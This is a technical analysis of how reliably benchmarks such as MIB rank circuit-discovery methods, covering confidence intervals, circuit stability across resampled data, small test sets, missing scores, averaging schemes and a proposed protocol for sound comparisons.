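| EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations | CMD | 11 | 0.026 | −0.022 to 0.075 |
| Five-step second-order correction and EAP-IG-inputs | CMD | 6 | 0.017 | −0.001 to 0.035 |
| EAP-IG-inputs and NAP-IG | CMD | 11 | 0.252 | 0.162 to 0.342 |
| EAP-IG-inputs and EAP | CPR | 11 | 0.63 | 0.23 to 1.04 |

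MIB's three versions of edge attribution are statistically tied on CMD. EAP-IG-inputs would need an average lead of about 0.03 over EAP and 0.05 over EAP-IG-activations to be clearly ahead. EAP-IG-inputs' leads over NAP-IG on CMD and over EAP on CPR are much larger than chance would explain.

No single threshold works for every pair of methods, because the interval depends on how consistently one method beats the other. On average, Zhang and Wang's correction leads its baseline by less than EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP-IG-activations, and the comparison covers fewer settings. Its interval still only just includes zero, because its CMD is never worse than the baseline's.

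These intervals are probably too narrow. The settings share models and tasks, so eleven of them contain less information than eleven independent ones would.

### Finding the circuit again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the discovery data change. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They varied the data in three ways:

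- bootstrapping the original prompts 100 times;
- generating new datasets for the same task;
- paraphrasing the prompts (except for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts were too simple).

The Jaccard index measures how similar two circuits are. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 72 in common have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

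| Task and model | Circuit error, bootstrap | Standard deviation | CV | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.027 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.051 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
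| Agreement, GPT-2 | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The edges changed most in the two Llama models on greater-than and IOI. An index of 0.33 means that two circuits of equal size share half their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2's circuit for subject–verb agreement meets this threshold. That result needs some caution, because the same row of their results reports both a KL divergence of exactly zero and disagreement with the model on 8% of prompts. These can't both be right, since zero divergence means that the circuit and the model have the same output distribution.

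Circuit error varied much less than the edges did, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. GPT-2 has the highest coefficients of variation mainly because its average errors are low.

On IOI in Llama, the average error is 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. Resampling the same prompts shouldn't quadruple the average error by itself, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in the number or source of the prompts.

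### Different edges, same score

Changing the method on fixed data had a similar effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its relatives on the greater-than task in Llama Instruct. Six had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, but two of those six circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared three of their 35 distinct edges, an index of 0.086.

In the same experiment, with the same aggregation and patching settings, EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations all had errors of 0.20 on greater-than and 0.69 on IOI. On subject–verb agreement, their errors were 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76. The bootstrap standard deviations for this model are 0.024, 0.051 and 0.032, so the gaps between methods are smaller than the variation within one method.

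This comparison doesn't show that benchmark rankings are equally unstable. Its IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. In circuits that small, changing one edge shifts the index a lot. For example, two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have an index of 6/8, which is below the proposed threshold. MIB's smallest circuit in GPT-2 has 32 edges, and the benchmark's score depends mostly on circuits hundreds of times larger.

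A ranking can also be stable when both methods' scores are not. Suppose method A has CMDs of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13 on three samples, and method B has 0.07, 0.11 and 0.15. Each method's score varies by 0.08, but A beats B by 0.02 on every sample. To judge whether a ranking is stable, we need to know how often one method beats another on the same resample, which Méloux and colleagues did not report.

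They also measured how much the scores of single edges vary across prompts in GPT-2. The exact patching effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, and the EAP score's standard deviation often exceeded its mean. They conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio is too low to identify stable circuits reliably from a limited sample. But a discovery method averages over prompts, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over MCQA's 110 training prompts is uncertain by about 10%, and the average over IOI's 10,000 by 1%. Errors of this size can reorder edges near the cutoff, especially on MCQA, but are too small to confuse a very strong edge with an irrelevant one.

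The edges that Méloux and colleagues found for the greater-than task in GPT-2 are consistent with this. Across 330 circuits from many configurations, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared. Seven of these were in more than 80% of the circuits, while about half were in fewer than 10%. The circuits may share a stable core while their other edges vary, but an unweighted Jaccard index can't distinguish this from circuits that vary throughout.

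Results also varied with the choice of counterfactual. When the researchers made counterfactuals by adding random noise to GPT-2's token embeddings, the amount of noise changed which edges they found. MIB avoids this by fixing its prompt pairs, so its rankings apply to those pairs.

### Fifty test prompts

MCQA has only 50 prompts in each test set, compared with 1,000 for IOI, and it supplies three of the eleven settings.

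Nobody has published the prompt-by-prompt scores needed to calculate the resulting error, but an invented example shows the rough scale. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is then 0.042 on MCQA (0.3/√50) and 0.009 on IOI. Every circuit size uses the same prompts, so the errors at different sizes tend to go in the same direction and not cancel out. The measured sizes account for about three quarters of the weight in CMD, so CMD's standard error is roughly 0.03 on MCQA and 0.007 on IOI. A gap of 0.02 could then be real on IOI but would mean little on MCQA.

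Noise also inflates CMD for very faithful circuits. A circuit whose true average faithfulness is exactly 1 will score slightly above or below 1 on any finite test, and CMD counts both deviations as errors. With the numbers above, such circuits would have an expected CMD of about 0.025 on MCQA.

A paired comparison, which tests both methods on the same prompts, can detect smaller gaps. If two methods each have a standard error of 0.03 and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.042. But a prompt that is hard for one circuit is often hard for another. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this standard error falls to 0.013. The 95% interval for a gap of 0.02 is then about −0.006 to 0.046, compared with −0.06 to 0.10 without pairing.

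### Public and private scores

The private test set provides a second measurement. The table compares the scores of EAP-IG-inputs on both sets. Mueller and colleagues published all the scores except the first three private ones, which come from Mondorf and colleagues.

| Setting | CMD, public | CMD, private | CPR, public | CPR, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
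| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

CMD barely changes in three of these settings, but it changes by 0.03 on MCQA. This change is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the three edge attribution methods on MCQA in Qwen-2.5.

The drop in CPR on ARC Challenge is far too large to be sampling noise. Noise would have to lower the circuits' weighted average faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.08. Even if faithfulness varied between questions with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two samples of 586 questions would have a standard error of only 0.12. A difference in how the two evaluations were run or an error in one of the published scores could explain the drop.

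Arad and colleagues state that all their circuit results for the 2025 shared task come from the private test sets. The competition entries do have private scores, but the baseline rows are MIB's public scores. All 69 baseline CPRs that appear in both sets of results match to two decimals, including the 0.98 on ARC Challenge and the 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2.

The hybrid ensemble's lead over the baseline in CPR on IOI in Qwen-2.5 shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15 when the baseline's score is also private. The same change turns improved edge selection's lead of 0.08 into a deficit of 0.02.

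### Missing cells

An average can also mislead because methods that need a lot of compute have no scores on large models. On the three settings where both methods have scores, EAP-IG-activations does better than UGS, with an average CMD of 0.030 against 0.087. But EAP-IG-activations averages 0.095 over all eleven of its settings, which is worse than the UGS average only because it includes the ARC tasks in Llama-3.1, where UGS has no scores.

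In the variance study by Méloux and colleagues, too, most of the gap between two averages comes from averaging over different cases. The study reports an average circuit error of 0.300 with new datasets and 0.150 with paraphrased prompts, but the second average leaves out subject–verb agreement, where the Llama circuits have errors above 0.7. Over the five combinations of task and model that both averages include, the errors are 0.164 and 0.148.

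If a method lacks a score in any selected column, MIB's leaderboard leaves its average blank and puts it at the bottom. This prevents the UGS mistake, but it also means that the method with the top average is only the best among those with complete results. To compare two methods, a reader can select only the tasks and models they share, and the leaderboard will recalculate the averages.

Another approach is to combine rankings instead of scores. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues formalise the problem of comparing systems when some scores are missing, and propose a method based on the partial rankings that the available scores provide. In MIB, however, scores are not missing at random. Exact patching has no scores on the larger models, and its results in GPT-2 poorly predicted even its results in Qwen-2.5, so no method of filling in missing scores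 can show how it would do in Llama-3.1.

### Two averages, two winners

For its sigmoid average, which it labels "Score", the leaderboard transforms each result x by

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 1)))

and averages the transformed values. This sigmoid is steeper than the standard one, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and centred on 1. A CPR of 1 becomes 0.50, and one of 3.20 becomes 0.99, so there is almost nothing to gain beyond that. (The standard sigmoid would give 0.73 and 0.96.)

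The plain and sigmoid averages can disagree about which method is better, as in this invented example:

| Method | CPR, task 1 | CPR, task 2 | Plain average | Transformed, task 1 | Transformed, task 2 | Sigmoid average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.70 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A has the higher plain average because of one very high score, while B has the higher sigmoid average because it does reasonably well on both tasks. The sigmoid average seems better suited to CPR, whose upper limit differs between tasks, but the leaderboard sorts by the plain average. MIB's top four baselines rank in the same order on both averages, with sigmoid averages of 0.69 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.62 for EAP-IG-activations, 0.47 for EAP and 0.45 for NAP-IG.

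### What a sound comparison would report

A comparison that could settle small gaps would start with the settings that every method can complete, and list any other results separately. It would then proceed as follows:

1. Draw perhaps 20 samples of training prompts in each setting, and run every method on each sample.
2. Test all the resulting circuits on the same test prompts with the same code, and save the logit differences for every prompt.
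3. Subtract one method's CMD from the other's within each sample, and do the same for CPR.
4. Resample both the discovery runs and the test prompts many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the average differences.

Step 4 has to include the test prompts because more discovery runs don't reduce the error from a small test set. If the difference between two methods varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, averaging 20 runs reduces that part of the error to 0.004, but the error of 0.013 from MCQA's 50 test prompts in the earlier example would remain.

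Repeating discovery many times is practical for some methods but too slow for others. At the speeds Zhang and Wang report for GPT-2, a hundred runs would take under three minutes with EAP and about eight minutes with EAP-IG-inputs. ACDC took 5.2 hours on 200 examples in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, so a hundred runs would take about three weeks.

The methods should also get equal compute, including compute used for tuning. Suppose each may use 16,000 backward passes on ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1. EAP-IG-activations needs 160 passes per prompt, so it can process 100 prompts. EAP-IG-inputs needs five and EAP needs one, so both can process all 1,119 training prompts with most of their passes left over. EAP-IG-inputs could use the extra passes for more interpolation steps, but plain EAP has no obvious use for them. A single compute limit would therefore favour some methods, and it would be fairer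 to plot each method's score against the compute it used. A second comparison with equal numbers of prompts would separate the quality of a method's scores from the amount of data it used.
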